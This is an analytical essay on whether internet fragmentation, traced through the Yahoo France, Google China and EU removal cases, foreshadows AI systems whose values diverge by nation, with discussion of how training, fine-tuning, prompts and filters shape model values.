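# Does the fragmentation of the internet predict AI systems with nationally divided values?

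## The forecast and the terms it uses

Internet fragmentation means that users in one place cannot reach, or do not see, what users elsewhere can. Over the past 25 years, governments have produced a good deal of it by blocking foreign sites, ordering companies to hide material that local law forbids, and passing data localization laws, which require firms to store or process data inside the country. The internet still has one worldwide system of addresses and one set of technical rules for moving data.

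Some writers expect artificial intelligence to divide as well, with each country or bloc using systems that carry its own values. They mostly mean chatbots and assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text. People ask these systems about history, religion and politics. If the answers came to depend on where a person lives, the division would be harder to notice than a blocked website, because the user would still get an answer.

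Reuben Steiger, a writer and entrepreneur, gave the forecast in its simplest form in May 2026, in The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?*. He writes that the internet has always run on shared infrastructure, chiefly the system that matches website names to computers, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates. But he says the ideal of a global commons has been breaking up for two decades. China built the Great Firewall, its national filtering system, Russia gave itself the right to disconnect from the global network, and the European Union enacted the General Data Protection Regulation, its privacy law. He says AI is "now traveling the same arc, faster". His evidence is the rise of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state builds, commissions or controls to depend less on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has put tens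 of billions of dollars into its company G42, France funds the developer Mistral, and India is debating a model for its 1.4 billion citizens. Steiger adds that the AI available to people already differs by country, since OpenAI's ChatGPT is unavailable in China, Russia and Iran.

Nearly all of that concerns who owns the technology and who may use it. An Indian model and a French one could still give the same answers. Nair (2026), in *The geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the answers could diverge. Countries may train models on different data, regulate them differently and set their own standards for acceptable content, and users in two countries could then receive substantially different accounts of the same event. Nair presents this as a possibility, and the argument can't go much further without measurements.

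The main doubt about the forecast comes from the economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*. Filtering and national controls have split the internet and the telephone system at the surface but never at the base, because a network gains value as it reaches more people. AI may not follow that pattern. She argues that whether it splits depends on which of its layers a single actor can control. Advanced chips, the machines that make them and the memory that goes with them come from a handful of suppliers, so governments can count them and stop them at a border. Models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters for anyone to download, run or alter, and nobody can recall the copies already spread around the world. Developers can also train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one, a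 technique called distillation that leaves almost no trace. She therefore expects an uneven split, in which hardware divides but models still cross borders.

That would reverse the internet's pattern, which matters for the forecast, but García-Herrero's argument is about capability, not values. A copied model carries the values its developer trained into it, and whoever copied it can then train in others. If models cross borders easily, one country's values could spread abroad, or every government could get a cheap starting point for its own version.

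### Core protocols, content and three kinds of fragmentation

Saying that something split "at the surface" assumes that the internet has levels. The bottom level consists of the core protocols, the shared rules for addressing, naming and routing that let any network exchange data with any other. They include the domain name system, the worldwide directory that turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. The content layer above them consists of the sites, services and speech that the protocols carry. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, describes the layers as largely independent of one another. This independence lets a government act on one layer without changing the others. It can order a newspaper to remove an article, or order local network operators to block the newspaper's site, and data still travels by the same rules.

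The most widely used classification of fragmentation follows this division. In *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) took the engineers' usual model of four technical layers (physical links, addressing, transport and applications) and added a fifth for content and transactions. They sorted 28 examples into three kinds. Technical fragmentation consists of conditions in the underlying infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging data fully or keep the internet from working consistently everywhere. Governmental fragmentation consists of state policies that constrain or prevent certain uses of the internet to create, distribute or reach information. Commercial fragmentation consists of business practices that do the same, for instance when a company shows a film only to viewers in certain countries. They also distinguish fragmentation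 "of" the internet, which breaks the infrastructure, from fragmentation "on" the internet, which divides what people do with it. They acknowledge that this distinction can blur, because a government that cares only about content may use the infrastructure to control it.

Their paper also notes that fragmentation varies in depth, from a nuisance that only engineers notice to an alternative address system backed by powerful governments, and that it need not be bad. A company that puts a firewall around its own network, for example, separates itself from the open internet for good reason. Differences between AI systems need not be bad either, since people in India lose nothing if a model is more accurate on Indian law than on American law.

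Buckridge's *Fragmentation* reports that a policy network of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion body, distinguishes fragmentation of the user's experience, of the technical layer, and of governance and coordination. Buckridge, a member of ICANN's board, complains that many conversations about fragmentation never get past what the word means, because people use it to mean whatever they most fear for the internet. His own, narrower concern is with the agreements that make up the internet's shared core, which settle who holds which numerical address, which master file of the naming system is authoritative, and which organisations may administer both. If those agreements failed, cables and software would not be enough to maintain that core.

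In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, Milton Mueller objects to the word "fragmentation." He observes that the internet was never whole in one sense, because it is a federation of separately run networks that have always decided which traffic to admit. But it has not broken apart either, since all of these networks use the same protocols, and every attempt to build an incompatible national internet has failed because of network effects, the gain in value that each user gets when more people join the same system. Mueller thinks most of what people call fragmentation should be called "alignment" (unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human intentions), because states are trying to make a global network match their territories. They filter content to fit local law, require companies to store data within the country, and steer buyers toward domestic suppliers.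 He stresses that the pressure comes from Brazil, Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States as well as from authoritarian governments.

Mueller may underestimate how deep into the internet's infrastructure states are now willing to reach. In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) describes governments that increasingly assert sovereignty by intervening in its physical and technical architecture. One of the six strategies in the paper is to subsidise new links that bypass particular points in the network. But a state that pays for a new cable generally wants it to carry ordinary internet traffic, so this qualifies Mueller's view more than it refutes it.

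If Mueller is right, the internet's record partly supports the forecast and partly weakens it. It suggests that any state, democratic or not, will try to make AI within its borders fit its law. The internet's core held, but his explanation relies on network effects, which seem much weaker for models. Networks with incompatible protocols cannot exchange messages, but someone who switches to a national AI model can still write to people who use other models. A popular model does attract more tools and developers, so switching has some disadvantages. Still, AI could divide more easily than the internet did in this respect.

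### Where values enter an AI system

Researchers infer a language model's values from its output. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give a measurable definition. They ask a model many questions on one topic, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and estimate the probability that each response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's "value" on that topic is the average of each probability across all the questions. Having such a value doesn't imply that the model believes anything. For example, a model with 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition leans in favour of immigration.

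Developers and governments can affect those numbers at five places.

National values could first enter a model through its training text. A model begins by learning to predict a very large body of writing, and the assumptions in that writing can show up in its answers. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, suggests that if countries restrict the movement of data in different ways, developers will have nationally separate bodies of text to train on, which could result in geopolitically antagonistic AI systems. The think tank presents this as a conceptual possibility. Only very strict rules would bring it about, because so much text is already public and widely copied.

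Post-training comes next and shapes how a model behaves once it has learned from the large body of text. Developers usually train the model first on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then show it pairs of responses and train it toward the one people preferred (preference optimization). Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through this process, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five responses to each question, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the responses.

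In one study, fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' values, and most of that change came early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, the neutral share of its responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, its neutral share hardly changed, but its supportive share rose by 15 points. Preference optimization with a standard dataset changed the values less, although one of the three methods tested raised support on climate change by 27 points. The study attributes the weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses tended to express the same values. Preference optimization could also change the model's values when the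 pairs were built to differ in values.

In that experiment, the small Qwen model shifted in the same direction as the small Llama model on each dataset, toward neutrality on WildChat and toward support on Alpaca. The choice of dataset mattered more than whether the base model came from China or the United States. The finding is weak evidence on its own, because the models are small and Bhatia and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of the original training text. But it suggests that datasets can carry values from one country to another. WildChat's neutrality probably came from the American chatbot whose conversations it records.

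Standing instructions are a third place where a model's values can be set. The company that runs an assistant can put a text before every conversation that tells the model how to behave, and it can write a different one for each country in an afternoon. How much these instructions achieve depends on the value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 models and treats each expressed value as the joint product of the model's parameters, the prompt around it and the reasoning it writes out before answering. Rewording the prompt was enough to change some values, but others changed only when the researchers retrained the parameters.

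An output filter is a separate program that checks a question or a draft answer and can block or replace it. It is the closest AI equivalent of website filtering, and it doesn't change the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves avoids the filter on the developer's website, but the model keeps the values it learned in post-training. A model can therefore seem more restricted on the developer's website than on a researcher's computer, so researchers comparing models need to state which setting they tested.

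The last place is the decision about who gets access, which determines which model's answers people see without changing the answers themselves. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, recount that on 13 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave the American developer Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Anthropic instead withdrew both models worldwide. If the models' values differ, a user abroad who switched to a Chinese or European model that day would have moved to a different value system because of an order unrelated to values.

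An AI value regime is the set of rules and training choices that determines what the AI systems used in a jurisdiction will say, refuse and favour.

### Three claims inside one forecast

The forecast that AI will divide by nation is really three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One assumption behind the forecast is that states will demand AI systems with different values. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports this with its finding that the United States and China project soft power through AI standards that embody different values. But governments often want sovereign AI for other reasons. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four arguments they make for it: the security of critical systems; economic gain with less dependence; models that reflect local language, law and norms; and influence over international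 rules. Only the third concerns what a model says, and even there a government could be content with good Hindi and a correct account of Indian tax law. Stephen Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* cites export controls on chips, infrastructure partnerships and bans on foreign platforms as signs that the digital economy is breaking up, but these are struggles over control rather than values.

It is also unclear whether values divide by country. García-Herrero and Dutta summarise *Four Internets*, a 2018 scheme by Kieron O'Hara and Wendy Hall that names four rival philosophies, two of them from the United States: an open internet from Silicon Valley, a commercial one from Washington, a rights-based one from Brussels and a paternal one from Beijing.

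Another claim is that developers will supply what states demand. Technically they can, sometimes at almost no cost, as the work on prompts and fine-tuning indicates. They would usually offer a regional version, a form of the product altered for one country by filter, instruction or further training. Commercial pressure might push developers that way and, in the worst case, produce a race to the bottom, in which each supplier lowers its standards to avoid losing the market to rivals. A company can also refuse or leave, as Anthropic's withdrawal shows, though the ninety-minute deadline makes that case weak evidence of what a firm would do with a year to prepare. The willingness of foreign suppliers matters a great deal because most governments depend on them. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can build every layer of AI for itself, from minerals and energy to models.

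The forecast's remaining claim is that nothing shared will last. On the internet, the core protocols stayed shared while much of the content above them divided. The counterpart in AI would be a shared floor, meaning a minimum standard that all suppliers keep in every market, or an unplanned common inheritance. Developers in many countries train their models on overlapping text and on the outputs of each other's models, and Zhang and colleagues found that models of different origins clustered in a narrow region of the range of human values. This finding does not show whether the resemblance would survive if governments tried to undo it.

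### What would count as divergence

Here, divided values means different answers to the same question that follow national lines. This excludes several things that people call fragmentation. Drake and colleagues did not count different languages and cultures as fragmentation of the internet, calling them "simply sources of difference", and it is sensible to treat AI the same way. An assistant that works in Hindi from servers in Mumbai and one that works in English from servers in Virginia have not diverged if they give the same answer about capital punishment. Two English-language assistants in the same data centre have diverged if one will discuss a massacre and the other changes the subject. A refusal counts as an answer, and so does an omission, even when the question is factual, because leaving out an event can carry as much political weight as an opinion about it.

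To support the forecast that values will "follow national lines", the gap between countries has to exceed both the variation within a single model and the variation among models from the same country. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a subjective task, choosing the emoji that fits a message, five times at a setting meant to keep randomness low, and the answers were inconsistent on more than half of the items. One pair of contrasting screenshots is therefore weak evidence of a national divide. Companies within one country also make different choices about post-training, and as the fine-tuning experiment showed, two datasets can pull the same model in different directions. The gap between countries could appear between rival companies or between two regional versions of one company's product, and either would affect a user in the same way.

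## Yahoo in France: how websites came to differ by country

In the spring of 2000, anyone in France with an internet connection could browse Nazi memorabilia on yahoo.com's auction pages. The sales were legal in the United States, but French law forbids displaying such items. According to UNODC, the United Nations crime office, the French penal code bars people from publicly wearing or exhibiting uniforms, insignia and emblems that recall those of the organisations condemned at Nuremberg.

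Yahoo already ran separate national sites. *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), a later ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, sets out the history of the dispute. Yahoo France published in French and followed French law, while yahoo.com was in English, ran on servers in California and aimed at Americans. But anyone in Paris could visit yahoo.com, and the French home page linked to it. On 5 April 2000 LICRA, a French association against racism and antisemitism, wrote to Yahoo's headquarters demanding that it stop the sales, "at least on the French Territory", within eight days. LICRA sued in Paris five days later, and the Union of Jewish Students of France joined the case.

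On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to block people in France from reaching the Nazi auctions through yahoo.com, along with any page that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. Americans could still bid, so to obey the order Yahoo would have to know which country each visitor was in. Yahoo told the court that no technology could do this reliably. It also argued that a French court had no authority over a service meant for Americans, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would stop anyone enforcing the order in the United States, and that filtering would cost too much and damage the internet as a "space of liberty".

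Gomez rejected the argument about authority. He reasoned that displaying the objects in France was itself the offence, and that Yahoo knew it had French visitors because it showed them advertising banners in French. The banners also weakened Yahoo's claim that compliance was impossible, since it must have been guessing where people were to choose which banners to show. He nevertheless appointed three experts, Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, to examine the technical question. Cerf, an early architect of the internet, later co-wrote the World Economic Forum paper on fragmentation.

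### How a website guesses a visitor's country

The County Court of Paris's *Interim Court Order* (2000) quotes the experts at length, and their explanation still describes the basic method of locating a website's visitors. Every packet of data carries the numerical address of its sender so that the website can reply. In 2000 most home users had no permanent address, and their internet provider lent them one each time they dialled in. But a provider could lend only the addresses allotted to it, and the internet's addressing authorities allot them in stages, from large networks to smaller ones to individual providers. Anyone can therefore trace an address back to the provider that holds it, and in 2000 several companies already sold databases that matched providers to places. A website's name doesn't reliably show its location, since yahoo.fr did not correspond to an address on a French network.

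To estimate how many French users this would catch, the experts used figures from the French association of access providers. About 79 percent of the connections its members handled used addresses that could be recognised as French. A survey found that 87 percent of people who went online from home used one of those members. Multiplying the two gives about 69 percent, and the experts' estimate was roughly 70.

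The other 30 percent could not be identified this way because an address records where a connection joins the internet, which is usually but not always in the user's country. Customers of AOL, a large American provider, appeared to be in Virginia, where the network that AOL used had its headquarters. Big companies often sent their staff's traffic through a private network that joined the internet in another country. Some people used "anonymizer" sites, which replaced the visitor's address with their own, much as a virtual private network does now. A person in France could also telephone a foreign provider and get a foreign address, just as a foreigner who dialled a French provider would appear to be in France. The experts warned that the 70 percent figure might not last, because providers were becoming more international and users more protective of their privacy.

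Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo also ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, and store the reply on the visitors' computers. They estimated that the two methods together would catch nearly 90 percent. Cerf disagreed, writing that users could lie, that many would regard the question as an invasion of privacy, and that it was unclear why people all over the world should have to answer it because of a French order. At the hearing, he accepted the figure of 70 percent. The 90 percent estimate deserves less trust because it depends on how many people would tell the truth to a site that was trying to keep them out, which nobody had tested.

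Yahoo also had to work out which listings to hide. This was fairly easy because sellers put the word "Nazi" in their descriptions to attract buyers. Yahoo could drop those listings from a French visitor's results, though it would miss items described without the word. Gomez added that Yahoo could check the delivery address and stop a sale to France even if it had misjudged where the buyer was.

On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day, or about $13,000 according to Religion News Service (2000). He made the order even though the experts had told him that at least one French visitor in ten would get past the filter. He found that Yahoo France, which had its own duty to warn users, had complied "in large measure".

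### Yahoo's change of policy and the American appeal

Gomez had mentioned a cheaper option. Yahoo already refused to auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, and he thought that adding Nazi symbols to the list would cost it very little. Yahoo soon did something similar. From 10 January 2001 it banned items worldwide that promote or glorify hate groups, including the Ku Klux Klan, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *National boundaries*. Software screened listings before they appeared, and sellers could appeal, the BBC reported. Within days Yahoo had removed thousands of items, though it still allowed coins and stamps issued by Nazi Germany, according to *Yahoo! Will Allow Nazi Stamps, Coins* (2001), an Associated Press report carried by News On 6.

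If the French order caused Yahoo's ban, an order about French users ended up stopping Americans from buying the same goods. Yahoo always denied the link and said it did not want to profit from items that glorify hatred, but an analyst quoted in IT World Canada's *Yahoo to ban Nazi artifacts* tied the decision to the French case. Yahoo announced the ban about six weeks after the ruling, so its denial is hard to accept in full. Public pressure could also have moved Yahoo. eBay extended its partial ban to nearly all Nazi items on its sites worldwide in May 2001, and *eBay Bans All Hate Item Auctions* attributes the change to criticism from groups such as the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation. The French case was probably one cause among several.

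Yahoo had meanwhile sued LICRA and the students' union in California, asking for a declaration that the French orders had no force in the United States. A district judge agreed in 2001 that the First Amendment barred enforcement. In January 2006 an appeal court of eleven judges dismissed the case by six votes to five without deciding that question. Three of the six held that American courts had no jurisdiction over the French associations. The other three accepted jurisdiction but thought the dispute was not ready for a decision, because nobody knew whether the French court would still find Yahoo at fault. The remaining five judges would have let the case proceed.

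The judges who thought the case premature stressed that the French orders limited access only for users in France. If Yahoo could comply without restricting Americans, it would in effect be claiming that the First Amendment protects what people in France may read, which the judges called a difficult and partly unresolved issue. They also thought it extremely unlikely that an American court would collect the fine, since US courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties. LICRA and the students had never asked the French court to impose one. Yahoo's denial that it had changed anything because of the orders also made it harder to show that they had harmed it.

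### Three answers to a national speech law

A company that faces a speech law it would not have chosen can hide the material only from people in that country (geoblocking), apply the law everywhere, as Yahoo in effect did, or leave the country. Twitter (2012) described all three options in a post on 26 January. It wrote that some countries' ideas about speech differed so much from its own that it would not be able to operate there. Other countries had similar ideas but banned particular things, such as pro-Nazi content in France and Germany. It said that until then it could obey those bans only by deleting a post worldwide, but that it would now be able to withhold the post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere.

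Each response burdens different people. Geoblocking doesn't change what people in other countries can read, but it gives a government most of what it wants with little trouble for the company, so it may make such demands easier to meet. Worldwide removal doesn't require the company to guess where users are, but it applies one country's law to everybody. If a company did this for every country, users would be left with only what no government objected to. Leaving the country lets the company keep its standards, but people there lose the service. Google responded in two ways in China, first offering a censored search engine and later withdrawing it.

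Twitter's critics worried about the removal demands. *Geolocation censorship to be applied by Twitter*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, reproduces an appeal by the American group Demand Progress, which urged the company not to "rationalize away totalitarianism" as a different idea. Twitter replied that it would act only on what it believed to be valid legal requests and would not screen posts in advance. It called the new method good for free expression because more posts would stay up in more places. That is right if the alternative was deleting posts worldwide, but critics were comparing the method with refusing the demands, and the announcement doesn't show how often Twitter would otherwise have refused.

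### The EU court on worldwide removal

European authorities sometimes objected to geoblocking because they thought it did too little. In 2014 the EU's highest court recognised what is often called the right to be forgotten, which lets people have a search engine drop certain links from the results for their name, even when the linked page is lawful. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google in May 2015 to drop such links from every version of its search engine, including google.com. Google removed them only from its European versions, so a French user could still find them on google.com. It then offered to also hide them from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in the complainant's country, whichever version that person used. The CNIL thought this was not enough and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

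In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of the CNIL's reasoning. It found that a link visible abroad may harm someone in Europe and that removing it worldwide would protect that person fully. EU legislators could require this, but had not done so. The court also noted that many countries do not recognise a right to have such links removed, and that the balance between privacy and freedom of information is "likely to vary significantly around the world". Google therefore had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries and, according to the court's press release, take measures to discourage people inside the EU from reaching them through other versions.

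By then Google had changed its search engine to choose the national version by the visitor's apparent location instead of the web address typed. In 2015 users could see another country's version by typing a different ending to the address, but after the change they had to disguise their location.

The court also said that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal, though it does not require it, so a national authority can still order it where appropriate, according to the summary in IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019). Nine days later the same court ruled in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). A Facebook user had posted insulting comments, visible worldwide, about Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. Facebook refused to take them down, and a Vienna court ordered it to, according to *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide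 access*, an account by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law allows a national court to order the worldwide removal of identical comments, and in some circumstances equivalent ones, provided that the order respects international law.

Facebook and digital rights activists called "equivalent" content a vague concept that could seriously restrict expression, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a European media law publication. Others welcomed the ruling because it did not require companies to search everything their users post. The two judgments are compatible, since both leave worldwide orders to national authorities. A European speech law can therefore lead to content being removed locally or worldwide, depending on what the court or regulator asks for. Where authorities insist on worldwide removal, people everywhere see the same thing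 because the stricter law applies to all of them.

### What a notice tells users

Under Twitter's new method, users in a country where a post was withheld would see a box reading "Tweet withheld" in its place. Twitter would also make notices about requests to withhold posts easier to find at Chilling Effects, a public archive of them. Readers who see the box know that a law has hidden a post, so they can look for it elsewhere or complain. The archive matters more to people abroad, who see the post as usual and would otherwise not know it was hidden in another country. Journalists can also use the archive to check whether a company gives in to one government more readily than to another.

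A notice does not restore the post, and it appears only if the company is willing to publish it. Notices also work less well for some removals. If Google announced that it had removed a link about a named person, it would hint at the information that person had a right to keep out of view.

Telling users that content has been withheld is harder with AI systems. Twitter could put a notice where a post had been, but a chatbot's answer won't show that something was left out unless the company builds the system to say so. OpenAI has promised to mark omitted content in ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates.

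### A border drawn on a shared network

The Paris case supports the part of the forecast about what states will ask for. A court in a democracy, acting on a complaint from private associations under an ordinary criminal law, ordered an American website to differ by country before most governments had thought much about the matter. Advertisers were already paying to vary what people saw by country, and Judge Gomez's order showed that the same technique could also be used to enforce a law.

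The order did not change the internet's core protocols, since Yahoo's servers would only have returned a different page to some visitors. The filter depended on those protocols, because a website can tell that a visitor is in France only if a single worldwide system has allotted the visitor's address. If France had built a separate addressing system, Yahoo could not have looked up where those visitors were.

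An AI company that runs its own chatbot can read the same IP addresses and give each country different instructions or filters, so it can do what Gomez asked of Yahoo with existing technology. This method fails with open-weight models that people run themselves, because the developer never sees a user's address.

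## Google in China: censored versions and their withdrawal

Judge Gomez needed Yahoo's help to keep French users away from its auctions. The Chinese government can block a foreign website without the owner's help, because it licenses the companies that carry data across the border. A foreign company that refuses to censor may therefore lose its Chinese users, while one that agrees has to set up inside the country and obey its law. Google tried both approaches between 2000 and 2010, and later prepared to offer a censored service again.

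### Blocking at the border and licences inside it

*Race to the Bottom* (Human Rights Watch, 2006) describes the filtering system that Google encountered in China. Nine state-licensed access providers held the connections to foreign networks, and thousands of smaller internet providers bought access from them and resold it to users. Technicians at both levels programmed their routers, the devices that pass data between networks, to refuse traffic containing certain web addresses or keywords. Users in China who typed Human Rights Watch's address got an error page that a typing mistake or a broken connection could also have produced, whereas Saudi Arabia showed users a page that announced the block and gave a contact for complaints. People could get around the Chinese filter with a proxy server, a computer abroad that fetches pages for them, but technicians kept blocking these servers, and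 users reported needing a new one every thirty minutes to two hours.

Inside the country the government relies on licences. Anyone who runs a website, blog host, chat room or search engine there must register and is liable for everything on it, including what users post. Officials reprimand companies that let forbidden material through, and can revoke their licences. They don't hand out a list of banned words, so companies build their own from what officials say in meetings, from complaints, and from tests of which addresses the border routers block. Managers admitted to Human Rights Watch that they tended to remove more than any rule clearly required, as one would expect of companies that have to guess what is forbidden. China has since given providers of generative AI a similar responsibility for what their systems produce.

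### The censored search engine of 2006

From 2000 Google offered a Chinese-language version of google.com from servers abroad, with no staff in China and no censorship of its own. In autumn 2002 the site became unreachable in China. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Elliot Schrage (2006), Google's head of public affairs, told a US House committee that the company had considered entering China under Chinese rules and decided against it, and that access largely returned within about two weeks.

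The filters stayed, though, and many politically sensitive searches never reached Google's servers. By early 2006 google.com was unreachable about 10 percent of the time and Google News nearly always. On average, Google pages took more than seven times as long to load as pages from Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the search market had risen from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent. Schrage blamed Google's decline mainly on the slowness, though he acknowledged that Baidu had improved its service and paid for a large marketing campaign.

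Google could avoid the border filters only by putting servers inside China, which required a licence that obliged it to censor its results. In January 2006 it launched google.cn on those terms and promised to keep the uncensored google.com running. Google put a notice on every google.cn results page from which it had removed a link, as it already did on national versions such as google.fr. It kept Gmail and its blogging service off Chinese servers, where the police could have demanded users' data. Yahoo, which stored Chinese users' email in the country, had given the authorities information that helped convict at least four government critics.

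Schrage argued that a fast, filtered search engine would give Chinese users more information than a slow one that was often unreachable. Most of their searches were for local matters such as news, weather and games, and Google estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of queries. He added that if Google stayed away, users would depend on companies that might care less about access to information. He also said openly that Google wanted the Chinese market. He conceded that the best argument for staying out was that Google should not take part in censorship at all, and he called the opposing view reasonable.

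The 2 percent estimate offers limited reassurance because it counts all queries equally, and a person may need to search only once to learn about the Tiananmen killings. The promise about google.com was also weak, since Chinese users told Human Rights Watch that their internet providers widely blocked the site. The Committee to Protect Journalists said in *CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China* (2006) that Western companies should use their superior technology and market dominance to resist censorship demands. This advice suited Google less well than it would have suited a market leader, because Baidu had already overtaken Google.

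Human Rights Watch also checked whether foreign search engines gave users more than Chinese ones did. Between May and August 2006 it searched for 25 websites, most of them politically sensitive. It ran the tests from both the United States and China to separate the companies' censorship from that of the border filters. Google.cn found 17 of the sites, Microsoft's MSN search found 15 and Yahoo China found 8. Baidu is hard to rank because it returned a link for every site and left any blocking to the border filter. When Human Rights Watch searched for names and phrases instead, Baidu removed many results without telling users.

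Yahoo China did little better than Baidu. A search for Dongzhou, a village where police had fired on demonstrators, returned about 371,000 results on the uncensored yahoo.com, and the first pages were mostly about the shooting. Yahoo China returned 106,000, and the first three pages had nothing about the shooting, only schools, businesses and other institutions with the same name. The tests supported Google's claim to offer more than its Chinese rival, but they also showed that foreign ownership did not guarantee fuller results.

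### Google's withdrawal and the claim of internet sovereignty

In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010) that an attack from China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property the month before and had hit at least twenty other large companies. The attackers seemed to want the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and they got limited information from two. Google also found that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China, probably after tricking them into giving up their passwords. Drummond gave these discoveries and the past year's efforts to restrict speech online as reasons for the decision. Google had followed the censorship rules for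 four years, so the attack and the surveillance were probably the deciding reasons.

After spending some weeks asking whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine in China, Google (2010) wrote on 22 March that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". From that day it redirected google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. It kept research and sales staff in China. Google no longer removed results itself, but mainland users' searches had to pass through China's border routers, as they had before 2006.

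Eleven weeks later, on 8 June, China's State Council Information Office published *The Internet in China* (2010), which set out the government's internet policy. It states that "Within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" and that foreigners and foreign companies there must obey Chinese law. It declares that Chinese citizens enjoy full freedom of speech online, but it also bans the publication of certain material, including anything that subverts state power, damages the state's honour, spreads rumours or promotes heretical ideas, and requires internet companies to use technical means to stop it. Saiget's *China defends Internet 'Great Firewall'* (2010) reported the document as a warning to foreign governments to respect China's online policies.

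Bandurski (2015), in *Internet sovereignty*, writes that the term formally entered Chinese politics with this white paper. He interprets it as a claim to control information within and across China's borders, even where that infringes the rights of people outside them. A Chinese commentary discussed by China Media Project (2015) describes the white paper and President Xi Jinping's later written address to an internet conference in Wuzhen as the policy's two founding events. The commentary warns that without such sovereignty the state would lose control of public opinion, leading to serious unrest.

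The white paper does not argue for leaving the global network. In it, China took pride in the Chinese proposals adopted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. China asked for all countries to have equal rights in managing the internet's basic resources and for a United Nations body to oversee the internet, but it wanted to build on the existing arrangements. It claimed authority over the content layer and sought a larger say in the core protocols.

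The same reasoning has since entered AI policy. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that a state should control the internet and data within its territory back to the white paper, and see a similar logic in European plans for cloud services that keep data inside the EU. In South Korea the concern extended to what models say. OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government denies that there is a dispute, and GPT-4's answer spurred efforts to build Korean models that would answer differently. These efforts are a direct example, in a democracy, of the demand that the forecast of nationally divided AI values depends on.

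### Dragonfly and LinkedIn

In August 2018 journalists revealed that Google was building a censored search app for China under the code name Dragonfly. Human rights groups objected, and many Google employees protested in an open letter. In December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a House committee that the company had no plans at that time to launch a search service in China. In July 2019 another executive told a Senate committee that Google had ended the project. Google never released the app, and it is not publicly known whether the Chinese government would have licensed it. The project shows that Google's managers were willing to reconsider the company's 2010 refusal to censor search results in China.

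LinkedIn, the American professional network, stayed longer. It opened a Chinese-language version in February 2014 and agreed to withhold from users in China any content that Chinese law forbade, using the method Twitter had announced two years earlier. In 2021 LinkedIn hid the profiles of several foreign journalists and academics from its Chinese users. That October it announced it would close the service, citing a more difficult operating environment and greater compliance requirements. It replaced the service with InCareer, a job-listings app with no feed and no way to post, and closed that too in August 2023.

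At one stage of this retreat, LinkedIn offered InCareer, a product for China with no user posts. Chinese licences make a company responsible for what its users post, so LinkedIn could avoid most of that burden by leaving posts out. InCareer had the same owner as LinkedIn but was not a social network. A regional version can filter the original's content, but it can also drop most of its features.

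### Did rivals' compliance drive the concessions?

Human Rights Watch named its report after its main argument, that companies were competing on how well they cooperated with the censors and would end up matching whichever censored most. Some of the evidence fits this argument. Schrage said one reason for Google to enter China was that its main competitors were there. Yahoo had signed the Chinese internet industry's "voluntary" pledge of self-discipline in 2002, before Google or Microsoft operated there, and said in its defense that the pledge added nothing to existing law. But neither Google nor Microsoft signed it when they arrived.

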